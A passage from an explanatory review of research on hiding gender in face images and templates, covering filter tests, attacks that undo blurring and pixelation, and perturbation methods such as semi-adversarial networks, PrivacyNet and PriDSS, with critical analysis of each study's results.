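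Zhao and colleagues also show that hiding a trait forces errors on tasks other than matching whenever the correct answers are distributed differently in the two groups. Suppose that 80% of women and 1% of men in a collection wear lipstick. If the altered images reveal nothing about gender, a lipstick detector must report lipstick equally often in both groups, so its error rates for women and men add up to at least 79 percentage points.

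### People the adversary has never seen

The lookup attack requires a labelled photograph of the same person. An advertiser who profiles strangers in bulk doesn't have one for most of them and must generalise from photographs of other people, so altering an image can offer more protection.

Suppose a system assigns every person a random number. The number identifies its owner perfectly, but someone who has collected the numbers and genders of a thousand other people learns nothing from it about the owner's gender. An adversary who knew everybody's number could infer gender with complete accuracy. The accuracy formula describes this second adversary because it assumes exact knowledge of both distributions, which a real adversary has to estimate from examples. Face templates behave partly like such a number and partly like a description of the person.

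Öztürk and colleagues tested how far a template can move towards the personal number. Their method, TEMPER, learns a linear map that shortens ArcFace templates. Training adjusts the map to make a gender classifier's output as uncertain as possible while keeping two templates of the same person about as similar as before. The researchers then trained four kinds of attacker on labelled, transformed templates and tested them on other people. When the best attacker's balanced accuracy was held to at most 52.5%, TEMPER correctly matched 82.4% of genuine pairs, compared with 76.7% for the best of ten earlier methods.

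For strangers, this comes close to hiding gender completely, though it causes many missed matches. The result comes from experiments with four kinds of attacker and doesn't rule out that a stronger one could succeed. The researchers warn that a newly trained attacker can sometimes still predict gender even when the classifier used in training does no better than guessing.

An earlier method shows how steep the trade-off can be. Razeghi, Rahimi and Marcel (2024), in *Deep Privacy Funnel Model*, trained a neural network to apply the privacy funnel to templates from two existing matchers. A weight sets how strongly training penalises information about gender. They measured gender accuracy on FairFace with a classifier trained on the altered templates, and matching on another collection, IJB-C:

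| Privacy weight | AdaFace: gender accuracy | AdaFace: genuine pairs matched | ArcFace: gender accuracy | ArcFace: genuine pairs matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 93.1% | 99.4% | 92.7% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 91.6% | 84.0% | 91.7% | 93.8% |
| 1 | 80.7% | 65.7% | 85.9% | 84.0% |
| 10 | 58.2% | 43.0% | 60.5% | 61.0% |

The lowest weight made matching noticeably worse and barely hid gender. Even the highest weight left gender accuracy well above 50%. The matching threshold also accepted one stranger in ten, so a door-entry system with a stricter threshold would reject even more people it should admit.

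At the highest weight, the same method leaves gender accuracy on MORPH near 85%, which is no better than always guessing the more common label. Even so, Razeghi and colleagues estimate that the altered templates contained 0.2 to 0.4 bits of information about gender, out of an original uncertainty of about 0.62 bits. Accuracy doesn't reflect this information because weak evidence for the rarer label seldom changes the classifier's answer. An adversary could still use the information to list people who are more likely than average to have that label.

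## Tests of blurring, pixelation, masking and face replacement

Most social media platforms and news agencies that hide faces still pixelate or blur them, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Image Obfuscation under Deep Learning-Assisted Privacy Attacks* by Tekli, Al Bouna and colleagues. These filters are usually meant to prevent identification, but they may not hide gender, because hair, clothing and the outline of the head can remain visible when the face is unrecognisable.

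### What each operation does to the pixels

Pixelation divides the picture into square boxes and gives every pixel in a box the box's average colour. Boxes of 4 by 4 pixels have the same effect as cutting the resolution to a quarter. Stubble, eyelashes and the edges of the lips disappear once they are smaller than a box, but long hair is many boxes wide and stays visible.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. A pixel x columns and y rows away gets a weight proportional to:

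e^(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²)

The standard deviation, σ, sets the strength of a Gaussian blur. With σ = 4, a pixel 4 columns away has 61% of the weight of the central one, and a pixel 12 columns away has about 1%. Blurring affects fine detail much more than coarse shapes. Light and dark stripes that repeat every P pixels keep a fraction e^(−2π²σ²/P²) of their contrast. At σ = 4, that is 0.7% for stripes that repeat every 8 pixels and 82% for stripes that repeat every 40. On a face 100 pixels wide, this blur removes the eyelashes but hardly affects the boundary between hair and skin.

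A filter's strength has to be judged relative to the size of the face. In *GANonymization*, Hellmann, Mertes and colleagues (2023) blurred faces scaled to 512 pixels, using windows 9 and 17 pixels wide. These blurs moved the face templates by an average of only 0.01 and 0.07, respectively, but preventing a match required a move of about 0.3.

Blacking out a region sets all its pixels to the same value, erasing their content but leaving the rest of the image unchanged. A patch over the eyes, nose and mouth leaves the hair, neck, clothing and often the jaw visible.

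Face replacement swaps the original face for a generated one. This removes the original pixels as thoroughly as a black patch does, but the new face has its own apparent gender. Many generators fit the new face to the surrounding picture, so someone with long hair and earrings is likely to get a face that looks female.

### Pedestrians behind five filters

Ruchaud, Antipov and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of privacy protection filters on gender recognition*, compared how well software and people recognise gender in filtered images. The images show whole pedestrians, many of them filmed by surveillance cameras, and not just faces. The researchers used five filters at three strengths each:

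| Filter | Effect | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Darkens the image by multiplying each pixel by 1 − α | α = 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Morphing | Moves shapes and colours towards those of another image | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Pixelation | Averages the colours in each square | 3, 5, 7 pixels wide |
| Gaussian blur | Averages each pixel with its surroundings | σ = 2, 4, 6 |
| K-means | Repaints the image in a few colours | 6, 4, 2 colours |

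They trained a neural network on 7,232 clear images and tested it on 321 others, 160 of men and 161 of women. Of the test images, 249 came from the same five collections as the training images, which probably made the task easier. They filtered only the test images, so the results apply to an attacker whose network was not trained on filtered images of pedestrians.

The network's accuracy stayed above 70% under pixelation and K-means, even at high strengths, but fell below 60% under morphing. Guessing would give 50%. The smallest images were 120 pixels high, so pixelating them into 7-pixel squares left about 17 rows of squares for the whole person and two or three for the head. Eyes and lips aren't visible at that size, so the network must have relied on hair, clothing and body shape.

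For the human test, the researchers filtered 300 images in all 15 ways, which gave 4,500 versions. They recruited 2,652 online workers, assigned 40 to each version, and never showed anyone two versions of the same image. Workers could answer "male", "female" or "I don't know", and the last answer counted as half right. The researchers discarded 198 workers whose timing was odd or who disagreed with the majority too often. Discarding workers for disagreement may have raised the human scores slightly, since people disagree most on hard images.

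People and the network did about equally well under blur, K-means and morphing. The network was about 10 percentage points better on pixelated images, and people were about 15 points better on darkened ones. Ruchaud and colleagues suggest that people did better on the darkened images because some workers turned up their screen brightness.

A program could also undo the darkening. At the highest strength, darkening turns a brightness of 200 into 20, and multiplying by ten restores it. Rounding leaves only about 26 of the original 256 brightness levels, but that is plenty for recognising a person's outline. The network's poor result on darkened images therefore shows only that it hadn't been trained on such images. Its result under morphing may have the same cause, because the researchers describe morphing as reversible and didn't train a network on morphed images to find out.

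The percentages don't apply to close-up photographs of faces. A pedestrian's skirt or shoulders can still indicate gender after the filter has erased the face, but a tight face crop leaves them out.

### Reshaping the body

Two members of the team went on to propose a filter specifically against gender recognition. Ruchaud and Dugelay, in *De-genderization by body contours reshaping*, first measured how ordinary filters affect identity and gender. They tested identity on photographs of faces and gender on 1,081 videos of people's whole bodies, again with networks and matchers that had seen only clear images:

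| Filter | Identity, from faces | Gender, from bodies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 81% |
| Strongest pixelation | 32% | 72% |
| Strongest blur | 32% | 61% |
| White outline on black | about 0% | 81% |

They conclude that the usual filters protect identity but not gender. The drops in accuracy are hard to compare because guessing gives 50% for gender and close to 0% for identity. The strongest blur removed about two thirds of the above-chance accuracy for both. Pixelation removed two thirds for identity but less than a third for gender, so the pixelation results support the conclusion better.

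About 80% of the videos show men. Ruchaud and Dugelay don't make clear whether the gender figures are averages over men and women, as their later figures are. If the gender figures aren't, a program that always answered "male" would have done nearly as well on the clear videos.

The result for the outline was their reason for changing the body's shape. Their first method moves each point p on the outline towards the nearest point q on a model figure:

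new point = α × p + (1 − α) × q

With α = 0.2 and a male model, the network labelled about 95% of men correctly but only 10% of women. The second method groups each point on the outline with its nearest neighbours, n points in all, and draws the smallest shape without dents that contains the group. This fills gaps such as the one between the legs. As n grows, the figure increasingly looks as if it is wearing a skirt, and the network labels nearly everyone female. At n = 18, the network's average accuracy for men and women reached the target of 50%. The outline was kept so that the activity could still be recognised, and it remained about as easy to recognise as before.

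Both methods reach 50% because the network gives almost everyone the same label. Its scores might still be higher for men than for women, in which case an adversary could move the threshold. The study doesn't report the AUC, which would show this. Ruchaud and Dugelay acknowledge that someone who knows α and the model figure might reverse the first method. They did not train a new network on reshaped outlines, so their experiment shows protection against only one fixed adversary.

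### Training on filtered images

*Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2024) credits Newton, Sweeney and Malin (2005) with distinguishing two ways to test a face matcher on filtered photographs. In *naive* recognition, the matcher compares a filtered photograph with clear ones on file. In *parrot* recognition, the adversary first applies the same filter to the photographs on file, which usually makes the matcher more accurate.

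Neural networks made the approach more powerful. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) trained networks on faces blurred with YouTube's tool, and they picked the right person out of 40 more than half the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. Tekli and colleagues identified 692 of 854 people (81%) from blurred faces, assuming an adversary who knew the filter, its settings and who was in the collection. An adversary who doesn't know the strength of the blur can still train a model on one strength and use it on others. Training on faces blurred with a 37-pixel window worked over the widest range of strengths.

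An adversary can also try to undo the filter and give the result to an ordinary matcher. Todt and colleagues built a network for undoing filters, which an adversary can train without knowing how the filter works, as long as they can run it. They filtered photographs of 4,500 celebrities, trained the network to recover the originals, and tested it on 300 other people. Of 15 methods, 11 were at least partly reversible.

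They attribute this to two processes. *Inversion* undoes the filter's operation, and works almost perfectly when the filter shuffles blocks of the picture in a fixed order, since shuffling deletes nothing. *Reconstruction* uses knowledge of what faces generally look like to fill in missing details, such as inferring the colour of one eye from the other. Blur and pixelation proved partly reversible because an average retains some information about the original pixels. By the data-processing inequality, restoration adds no information about the person, but it helps an ordinary face matcher.

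When a black bar covered the eyes, restoration was less accurate than parrot recognition, apparently because wrongly reconstructed eyes cause more matching errors than missing ones. The adversary also has to train on the right filter. Accuracy fell as the training blur became less like the blur on the target images, and training on a different kind of filter worked poorly.

All these results concern identity, so they bear on gender only through the lookup attack, which needs labelled photographs of the same people. An adversary who identifies 81% of them correctly, and picks someone of the right gender in half of the remaining cases, gets the right gender for about 90%. For people not in those photographs, the adversary needs a gender classifier trained on filtered faces, which these experiments did not include.

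How well a method hides identity is also a poor guide to how well it hides gender. The methods that best resisted reversal were DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN, which generate a new face, and two versions of k-Same. For each of them, at most 15% of identifications from the restored images succeeded. But Hellmann's team found that classifiers can still learn gender from the faces that CIAGAN and DeepPrivacy's successor generate.

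### A mask over the face

Tamboli, Punyamoorty and colleagues (2026), in *PRIVATEEDIT*, tested masking against vision-language models. Their app is for people who want an online service to turn a snapshot into, say, a professional headshot without seeing their face. It covers the face on the user's own device, sends the rest of the picture to the service, and puts the original face back into the edited version. If M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, the service receives:

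masked image = (1 − M) × original + M × constant

The mask covers the cheeks, nose, eyes and mouth. Hair, clothing and background remain.

The researchers asked three models, Gemini, Grok and LLaMA, about seven traits in 100 frontal photographs from CelebA. They measured recognition with the *F1 score*, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases the model finds, and is 1 for a perfect model. Masking had little effect on gender recognition, but it lowered the F1 score for moustaches from 0.88 to 0.36 and for beards from 0.87 to 0.50.

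They also tried smaller masks:

| Mask size | Gender | Beard | Moustache | Brown eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

Replacing the smallest mask with the full one lowered the gender score by only 0.05. Tamboli and colleagues suggest that the models used hairstyle, clothing and the jawline, and they list this as a limitation of their method.

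The paper also formally claims that the masked image has zero mutual information with facial traits such as beards and eye colour, because the app removes all facial pixels. If so, no adversary, however capable, could infer these traits from the image better than by guessing. The results for beards and moustaches allow a rough check of this claim.

Without any information, the best F1 score comes from answering "yes" every time. If a share p of people have the trait, that score is 2p / (1 + p). In the CelebA validation set that Hellmann's team used, about 19% of faces have a beard and 5% a moustache, so the scores would be 0.33 and 0.09. The models scored 0.50 and 0.36. A sample of 100 photographs contains only a few moustaches, and the researchers may have drawn an unusual sample, but the scores suggest that the models had some information.

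Removing the pixels of a beard removes the direct evidence for it, but the rest of the picture still makes a beard more or less likely, because hair and clothes indicate gender and nearly everyone with a beard is a man. In that same validation set, answering "beard" for every man and for no woman would score 0.64. The claim would hold only if facial traits were unrelated to everything outside the mask. Tamboli and colleagues acknowledge that the surroundings reveal gender, so the surroundings must also reveal something about beards.

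The mask may also reveal more than the formula implies. A full beard can extend below it, and the software is described as blending a drawing of edges into the mask, whereas the formula has a constant there. If those edges come from the face, they could show the shape of the features underneath.

In other respects, the test may exaggerate the protection. Accuracy on brown eyes fell from 0.91 to 0.05. If the models had been answering yes or no, an adversary could reverse the answers and be right 95% of the time. More likely, the models often answered that the eyes weren't visible, and the researchers counted this as wrong. Some of the drop for moustaches could have the same cause. A model that gives no answer may still guess well if the prompt requires a guess.

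### Replacement faces that keep gender

Designers of face replacement methods usually want to keep gender. *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism* (Celona, Bianco and Schettini, 2026) describes anonymisation as removing identity while preserving attributes such as gender, age and race, which keeps the altered pictures useful for training other software. *Controllable Localized Face Anonymization Via Diffusion Inpainting* (2025) used male faces to guide the replacement of men's faces and female faces for women's. It describes a rival system's tendency to sometimes change gender as a shortcoming.

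Some systems explicitly infer gender and then generate a new face to match. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (2026), a method for videos, runs DeepFace on the original to estimate age, gender, race and emotion. It then puts the results into a prompt for an image generator, such as one for a portrait of "a middle-aged Asian female". If DeepFace misgenders someone, their new face will probably show the wrong gender too.

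Replacing a face with a generated one can make gender easier to infer. *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy* (2021) describes a version of its method that takes each person's gender label as input along with the photograph. In some cases, a gender classifier did better on the altered faces than on the real ones because the generated faces displayed gendered features more prominently.

*Reverse Personalization* (2025) provides the most direct measurements of how often face replacement preserves apparent sex. Its method lets the user choose which attributes to keep. When set to match the original, it produced a face of the same apparent sex in 99.5% of cases on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, and 98.6% on another collection. An older method, FALCO, did so in 89.1% of cases on CelebA-HQ.

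*Attribute-preserving Face Dataset Anonymization via Latent Code Optimization* (Barattin, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2023) introduces FALCO. Like Kirchler and colleagues' editing tool, FALCO swaps some of the layers in an image generator, here StyleGAN2. Of the 18 layers, it keeps those that control pose, colour and background, and replaces the five that matter most for identity with those of a similar-looking generated face. It then adjusts these five layers so that the new face differs from the original according to a face matcher, but is as similar as possible according to a general model of faces, which captures traits such as age and expression. This adjustment doesn't explicitly preserve gender, but a similar face normally has the same gender.

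Both Barattin's and Hellmann's teams tested what a classifier can learn from such images. They trained classifiers on altered faces with the original labels, which works only if the faces still show the trait:

| Training images | Hellmann and colleagues, F1 for "male" | Barattin and colleagues, accuracy for "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.98 | not reported |
| DeepPrivacy2 (Hellmann), DeepPrivacy (Barattin) | 0.94 | 79.2% |
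| CIAGAN | 0.93 | 68.9% |
| GANonymization | 0.88 | not tested |
| FALCO | not tested | 83.8% |

For CIAGAN, Hellmann and colleagues' F1 score of 0.93 corresponds here to an accuracy of about 95%, far above the 68.9% that Barattin and colleagues reported. Differences in method may explain the gap. Hellmann and colleagues used a larger network and 166,223 training images, while Barattin and colleagues used a small network and a collection of only 30,000 images, and the test images may also have differed. The higher figure is the better guide to how well CIAGAN hides gender, because an adversary can choose the better classifier.

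GANonymization is an exception because its designers wanted to discard gender. The program reduces a face to 478 landmarks, draws them as white dots on a black background, and uses a generator to turn the dots into a new face. The dots leave out hair, skin colour and beards. The designers ran an attribute classifier on the faces before and after this process. It no longer found a moustache in 99% of the faces that originally had one, but it dropped the male label from only 27.62% of the faces it had originally labelled male.

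Hellmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the method dilutes gender, and point out that a rate of 100% would mean that every new face looked female. But the label stayed the same for 72% of the men, and the F1 score of 0.88 suggests that a classifier trained on such faces can do better.

The landmark dots contain no colour, yet 95% of the faces that wore lipstick in the original images also wore it in the generated ones. The researchers attribute this to training the generator on photographs of celebrities, among whom women wearing make-up are common. That doesn't explain how the generator chose which faces to give lipstick. It probably didn't give it to nearly everyone, because the classifier still labelled most of the men male. It most likely relied on the arrangement of the landmarks, since the proportions of men's and women's faces differ on average. The generator therefore seems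 to infer gender from the shape of the face and then add the make-up that usually goes with it.

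## Tests of gender-hiding perturbations against fixed classifiers

Other methods alter a photograph to hide gender while keeping the image usable for face matching. Nearly all were tested against fixed classifiers, so the results rarely show how well a retrained classifier would do.

### Morphing towards another face

Othman and Ross (2014), in *Privacy of Facial Soft Biometrics*, combined each photograph with another person's face. A typical morphing program marks the same landmarks on both faces, such as the corners of the eyes, and then averages their positions and the colours around them:

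morphed face = α × original + (1 − α) × other face

If the corner of a man's jaw is 60 pixels from the centre of his face and a woman's is 52 pixels from hers, setting α to 0.5 puts the corner 56 pixels from the centre of the morphed face. Lowering α suppresses more of the original gender. Othman and Ross tested this on MUCT, a collection of photographs of 276 people, and found that the morphed images could still be used for face recognition. They call the results preliminary.

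A later comparison by Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues (2017), in *Semi-Adversarial Networks*, was less favourable. On faces from four collections, morphing raised a commercial gender classifier's error rates from 2–9% to 41–54%, close to guessing. But a commercial face matcher did so badly on the same images that the researchers regard them as de-identified, which is not surprising, since part of a morphed face comes from another person.

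In *Gender Obfuscation through Face Morphing*, Wang, Kelly and Veldhuis (2021) report that their morphs defeat gender classifiers and remain usable for identity checks. They also studied whether the morphing can be reversed.

Morphing changes the shape and colouring of the whole face, so it may also affect what people see, and image compression should barely weaken its effect. Later methods mostly make smaller changes.

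### One small step for every pixel

An adversarial perturbation is a pixel change computed to make a particular model answer wrongly. The fast gradient sign method computes one in a single step:

altered image = original + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

The loss measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. Its gradient gives, for each pixel, how much the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel changes by the same small amount, ε.

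Suppose a simple classifier multiplies the brightness (0 to 1) of each of the 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels in a greyscale photograph by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A man's photograph gives a total of z = +3, or 95% "male". The method darkens every pixel with a positive weight by ε = 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers z by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but together they lower it by about 5, to −2, or 12% "male".

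No pixel has changed by more than 1% of the brightness range, so the change is hard to see. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift z by about 0.02. The method works because it uses the classifier's own weights. A classifier with unrelated weights would respond to the change much as it does to random noise.

### Anonymising chosen attributes

Chhabra, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Anonymizing k-Facial Attributes via Adversarial Perturbations*, took many small steps instead of one. For a man's photograph, their program looks for the altered image that makes this total as small as possible:

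max(0, P(male) − P(female)) + (sum of squared pixel changes)

P is the probability that the classifier gives to each label. If the classifier starts at 90% "male" and 10% "female", the first term is 0.8, and this term reaches zero once "female" is at least as likely as "male". The second term keeps the image close to the original. The program can also preserve other traits by adding a similar term that keeps each of their labels unchanged. It can preserve identity by adding the distance between the original and altered face templates. The program runs for up to 10,000 steps per image.

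The classifier was a version of the VGGFace network. On MUCT it had correctly labelled 3,367 of 3,706 images, but after perturbation it mislabelled every one. On CelebA, the researchers suppressed gender, smiling and attractiveness together. The share of men labelled correctly fell from 87.7% to 3.9%, and the share of women from 80.4% to zero. Two face matchers did almost as well on the altered images as on the originals.

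After the alterations, anyone who ran the same classifier on MUCT and reversed its answers would be right every time, up from 91% on the original photographs. The gain comes from the true labels, which Chhabra and colleagues used to alter only the images the classifier had gotten right, leaving its existing errors in place.

The test used only the classifier that the perturbations were computed against, and that classifier was not retrained. The method is meant to leave the picture looking the same, so people can presumably still tell the person's gender.

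They also didn't compress or resize the images, which could matter a great deal. Resizing averages neighbouring pixels, so the changes to a brightened pixel and a darkened one beside it may cancel out, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. The papers on semi-adversarial networks, PriDSS and mutual-information perturbation don't include tests of compression or resizing either.

### Semi-adversarial networks

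A person posting a selfie doesn't know which classifier an advertiser will run on it, so Mirjalili's team wanted alterations that would also work on unfamiliar classifiers. They trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a smaller description and then rebuilds an image from it. Two helper networks, a gender classifier and a face matcher, guide the training. The team calls the system *semi-adversarial* because the rebuilt image should fool the gender classifier, but the face matcher should still match it to the same person. After training, the autoencoder alters new photographs without the helpers.

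The autoencoder also receives a *prototype*, the average of either the 65,160 male or the 92,190 female images in its CelebA training set. It first combines the photograph with the prototype of the person's own gender, then adds a prototype again just before the last layer. Adding the opposite-gender prototype at this step produces the protected version, while adding the same-gender prototype produces a version that should keep its label.

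Three loss terms control the training:

- picture loss = sum over all pixels of S(original, same-gender version)
- gender loss = S(y, g(same-gender version)) + S(1 − y, g(protected version))
- matching loss = ‖R(same-gender version) − R(original)‖²

Here y is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, g is the helper classifier's "male" score, and R is the helper matcher's template, a list of 2,622 numbers. S is the cross-entropy, S(t, p) = −t ln p − (1 − t) ln(1 − p). When the label t is 0 or 1, S is small if the score p is close to t.

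If a man's same-gender version scores 0.9 and his protected version scores 0.3, the gender loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.7, or about 0.46. If the protected version's score falls to 0.05, the loss drops to about 0.16. Training therefore pushes that score below 0.5 and towards a confident wrong answer.

The researchers first trained the autoencoder on the picture loss until it could reproduce ordinary photographs. They then trained it on the gender and matching losses, weighted equally. They required a correct label for the same-gender version because, without this requirement, the autoencoder learned changes too specific to the helper classifier.

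They tested the protected versions with the research program IntraFace and two commercial products, a gender classifier and a face matcher, none of which had taken part in the training. The matching figures are for a threshold that accepts 1% of strangers:

| Collection | IntraFace gender errors | Commercial gender errors | Genuine pairs matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 19.7% → 39.3% | 2.2% → 13.6% | not reported |
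| MUCT | 8.0% → 39.2% | 5.1% → 25.4% | 99.9% → 98.4% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 33.4% → 72.5% | 2.8% → 18.8% | 90.3% → 83.5% |
| AR | 16.9% → 53.8% | 9.3% → 26.9% | 95.0% → 90.8% |

The commercial classifier still correctly classified 73% to 86% of the protected images, so the method hid gender from it much less effectively than morphing did, though it preserved face matching far better. IntraFace's 72.5% error rate on Labeled Faces in the Wild falls to 27.5% if the adversary swaps its male and female answers, which is lower than its error rate on the original photographs.

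Matching was less accurate for the protected images, partly because the matching loss applies only to the same-gender versions. Those versions matched almost as well as the originals.

### Several networks for unknown classifiers

A single autoencoder fooled some classifiers much better than others. In *Gender Privacy*, Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2018) therefore trained five autoencoders, each with its own helper classifier. They wanted the helpers to make different mistakes, so they started each from different random weights. For each helper, they also added 40 copies of a random tenth of the Black people's images in the training set. The added copies lowered the helpers' average error rate on MORPH, where most faces are of Black people, from 6.3% to 5.6%.

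They also replaced the two prototypes with eight, one for each combination of gender, age group and race. For example, they combine a young white woman's photograph with the average face of young white men, which reduces unwanted changes to her apparent age or race.

The researchers tested the outputs of the five autoencoders on nine gender classifiers that were not used in training. For each classifier, at least one autoencoder lowered its accuracy, but some outputs made gender easier to classify than it was in the original photographs. Choosing the most protective version of each photograph would require knowing which classifier the adversary will use. Picking one of the five at random is more realistic, and in most cases it worked better than the original single network.

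A random choice also makes it harder for an adversary to reverse the answers, because they don't know which labels are wrong. An adversary with access to the autoencoders could still train a classifier on a mixture of all five outputs, but the experiment did not test this. One of the nine classifiers averaged its scores over seven copies of each image with different lighting and contrast. This was the experiment's closest test of ordinary image processing, but it did not include compression or resizing.

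Mirjalili and colleagues concede that a person may still recognise gender in the images the original network produces, and that in principle some classifier could therefore do so too.

A further version chains the autoencoders so that each one alters the output of the one before. Mirjalili (2020), in *Semi-Adversarial Networks for Imparting Demographic Privacy to Face Images*, reports that a chain of three brought the equal error rate (EER) for gender to about 50%, averaged over six unseen classifiers and four datasets. Average matching performance stayed comparable to that on unaltered images. However, classifiers that are not guessing can also average 50%, for example if one has an EER of 35% and another 65%.

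### PrivacyNet

*PrivacyNet* (Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross, 2020) extended the idea to race and age. The user chooses whether to change gender, whether to change race, and whether to leave age alone or change it to one of three groups. That gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations, or 15 without the one that changes nothing.

PrivacyNet is a *generative adversarial network*, in which a generator makes images and a second network tries to tell them from real photographs. Training minimises this total for the generator:

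realism + 4 × attributes + 4 × matching + 4 × reconstruction

The realism loss is high when the second network recognises the image as generated. The attribute loss is high when a classifier doesn't assign the chosen labels, such as "female" for a man's photograph. The matching loss is the squared distance between the face templates of the original and altered images. For the reconstruction loss, the generator changes the altered image back to the original labels, and the loss is the sum of the remaining pixel differences from the original photograph. The reconstruction loss was meant to keep the images realistic, but it also rewards alterations that the generator can undo.

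The researchers trained PrivacyNet on about 196,000 images from CelebA and MORPH and tested it on five datasets. When they set it to alter gender, the commercial classifier's equal error rate rose to between 20% and 40%. For the research programs IntraFace and AFFACT, the rate exceeded 60%.

At an EER of 30%, the commercial classifier is still right about 70% of the time. An adversary who notices the reversal could swap the labels and turn an EER of 65% into 35%, so the two results amount to similar protection against that adversary, and neither shows that gender is hidden. The researchers didn't retrain any of the three classifiers.

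Matching accuracy stayed close to that on the original photographs. Without the matching loss, the network disguised gender more strongly and produced more realistic faces, but matching became much worse. A developer can therefore balance these effects by adjusting the weight of that loss.

Mirjalili's thesis also examined what PrivacyNet changes. On men's faces, it removes beards, moustaches and forehead wrinkles, and sometimes adds lipstick or blush or slightly alters the nose and eyes. On women's faces, it removes lipstick and blush and darkens or roughens the areas where a beard or moustache would grow. These are mostly the cues that mattered in the editing experiments. PrivacyNet doesn't change clothing or hairstyle, because its helper classifier was trained only on the face area.

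Online workers recognised gender in the full altered portraits about as well as in the original images, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers cropped the portraits to the face. The commercial classifier did worse on both the full and the cropped versions.

Mirjalili had first shown eight cropped, altered faces to 11 volunteers. They answered "don't know" 15 times, and 40 of their other 73 answers (55%) were right. That is close to chance, but eight faces is a very small sample. Mirjalili concludes in the thesis that the method can fool human observers, but the results support this only for tight crops, and a friend looking at an ordinary selfie would probably not be fooled.

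### PriDSS

PrivacyNet often leaves visible flaws in a picture. In *Enhancing Gender Privacy with Photo-Realistic Fusion of Disentangled Spatial Segments*, Rot, Križaj and colleagues (2024) aimed to produce images that look like normal photographs and hide gender from people as well as classifiers. For their method, PriDSS, they assume that the eyes, nose and mouth contain more information about identity, while the face as a whole reveals gender through cues such as smooth skin or a beard.

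The image generator StyleGAN2 produces faces from lists of numbers. PriDSS combines the list for the original face with the list for a generated face of the opposite gender. Using a separate program that divides the picture into regions, it keeps the eyes, nose, mouth, hair and background from the original and takes the skin and any beard from the other face. StyleGAN2 then turns the combined list into a picture without visible seams.

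The program repeats this with several faces of the opposite gender and scores each result:

score = |2 × P(male) − 1| − similarity to the original

The first part is zero when a gender classifier is exactly undecided and 1 when it is certain. The second part comes from a face matcher. Rot and colleagues show three candidates for one woman:

| Candidate | P(male) | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
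| A | 0.596 | 0.711 | −0.519 |
| B | 0.546 | 0.707 | −0.615 |
| C | 0.490 | 0.682 | −0.662 |

C has the lowest score, which is best, because it leaves the classifier almost undecided, though it is slightly less similar to her. Aiming for 0.5 is better than aiming for the wrong answer, because an adversary gains nothing by swapping the labels.

The researchers tested PriDSS and PrivacyNet on the same 2,000 faces, half of them male and half female:

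| | Original | PrivacyNet | PriDSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender AUC | 0.981 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Matching EER | not applicable | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Difference from real-looking images (FID) | not applicable | 57.5 | 25.4 |

PrivacyNet's AUC was slightly closer to the guessing level than PriDSS's, and its matching EER was about a tenth as high. PriDSS did better on appearance, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance in the last row. This distance compares a neural network's features for the altered and original images, and a lower value means they are more alike.

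The AUC results come from one classifier, DeepFace, which the researchers didn't retrain. They don't say whether DeepFace also helped select the candidates. If it did, its uncertainty about the final images would partly result from that selection, and other classifiers might do better. PrivacyNet's results also vary widely between classifiers, from an AUC near chance with DeepFace to an EER of only 20% to 40% with the commercial product.

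All 2,000 faces were generated by StyleGAN2, so the experiment skipped a step that real photographs require. PriDSS would first have to find numbers from which StyleGAN2 could reproduce the photograph, and any detail lost in that step could make matching worse.

An adversary who knows how PriDSS works has another advantage, because the hair always comes from the original person and the skin from someone of the opposite gender. A classifier trained on such images could learn to rely on the hair and perhaps to treat the skin as a sign of the opposite gender. PriDSS withstood three attempts to restore the original gender cues, but those attempts still used a fixed classifier. Rot and colleagues show convincing example pictures but report no experiment in which people guessed the gender, so it is unclear whether the method fools human viewers.

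### Fooling a classifier and mixing the groups

Rezgui, Strisciuglio and Veldhuis (2024), in *Enhancing Soft Biometric Face Template Privacy with Mutual Information-Based Image Attacks*, distinguish between fooling a classifier and making the two groups inseparable. Suppose men's templates score around +2 on some scale, women's score around −2, and a classifier divides them at zero. Moving each group 4 units towards the other puts the men around −2 and the women around +2. The fixed classifier is now nearly always wrong, but one retrained on the moved templates is nearly always right. Moving each group 2 units instead puts both at zero, where no classifier can separate them on this scale.

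The researchers therefore perturb the photograph to reduce the mutual information between its face template and the gender label:

altered image = original − ε × sign(gradient of the estimated information)

They estimate the information with a small neural network that predicts gender from the template. The estimate is the average logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label, minus the same average when each label is taken from a randomly chosen person. If the network always gives the right label a probability of 90% and the groups are the same size, the estimate is ln 0.9 − ½(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1), or about 1.1. If it always gives both labels 50%, the estimate is zero. The estimate is designed as an upper limit on the information, so it can exceed the amount present.

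They ran two tests on templates from the face matcher ArcFace. The first used a fixed classifier trained on unaltered images. For the second, they trained three kinds of classifier on templates of the altered images and averaged their accuracy. The second test is the only experiment here with retrained classifiers.

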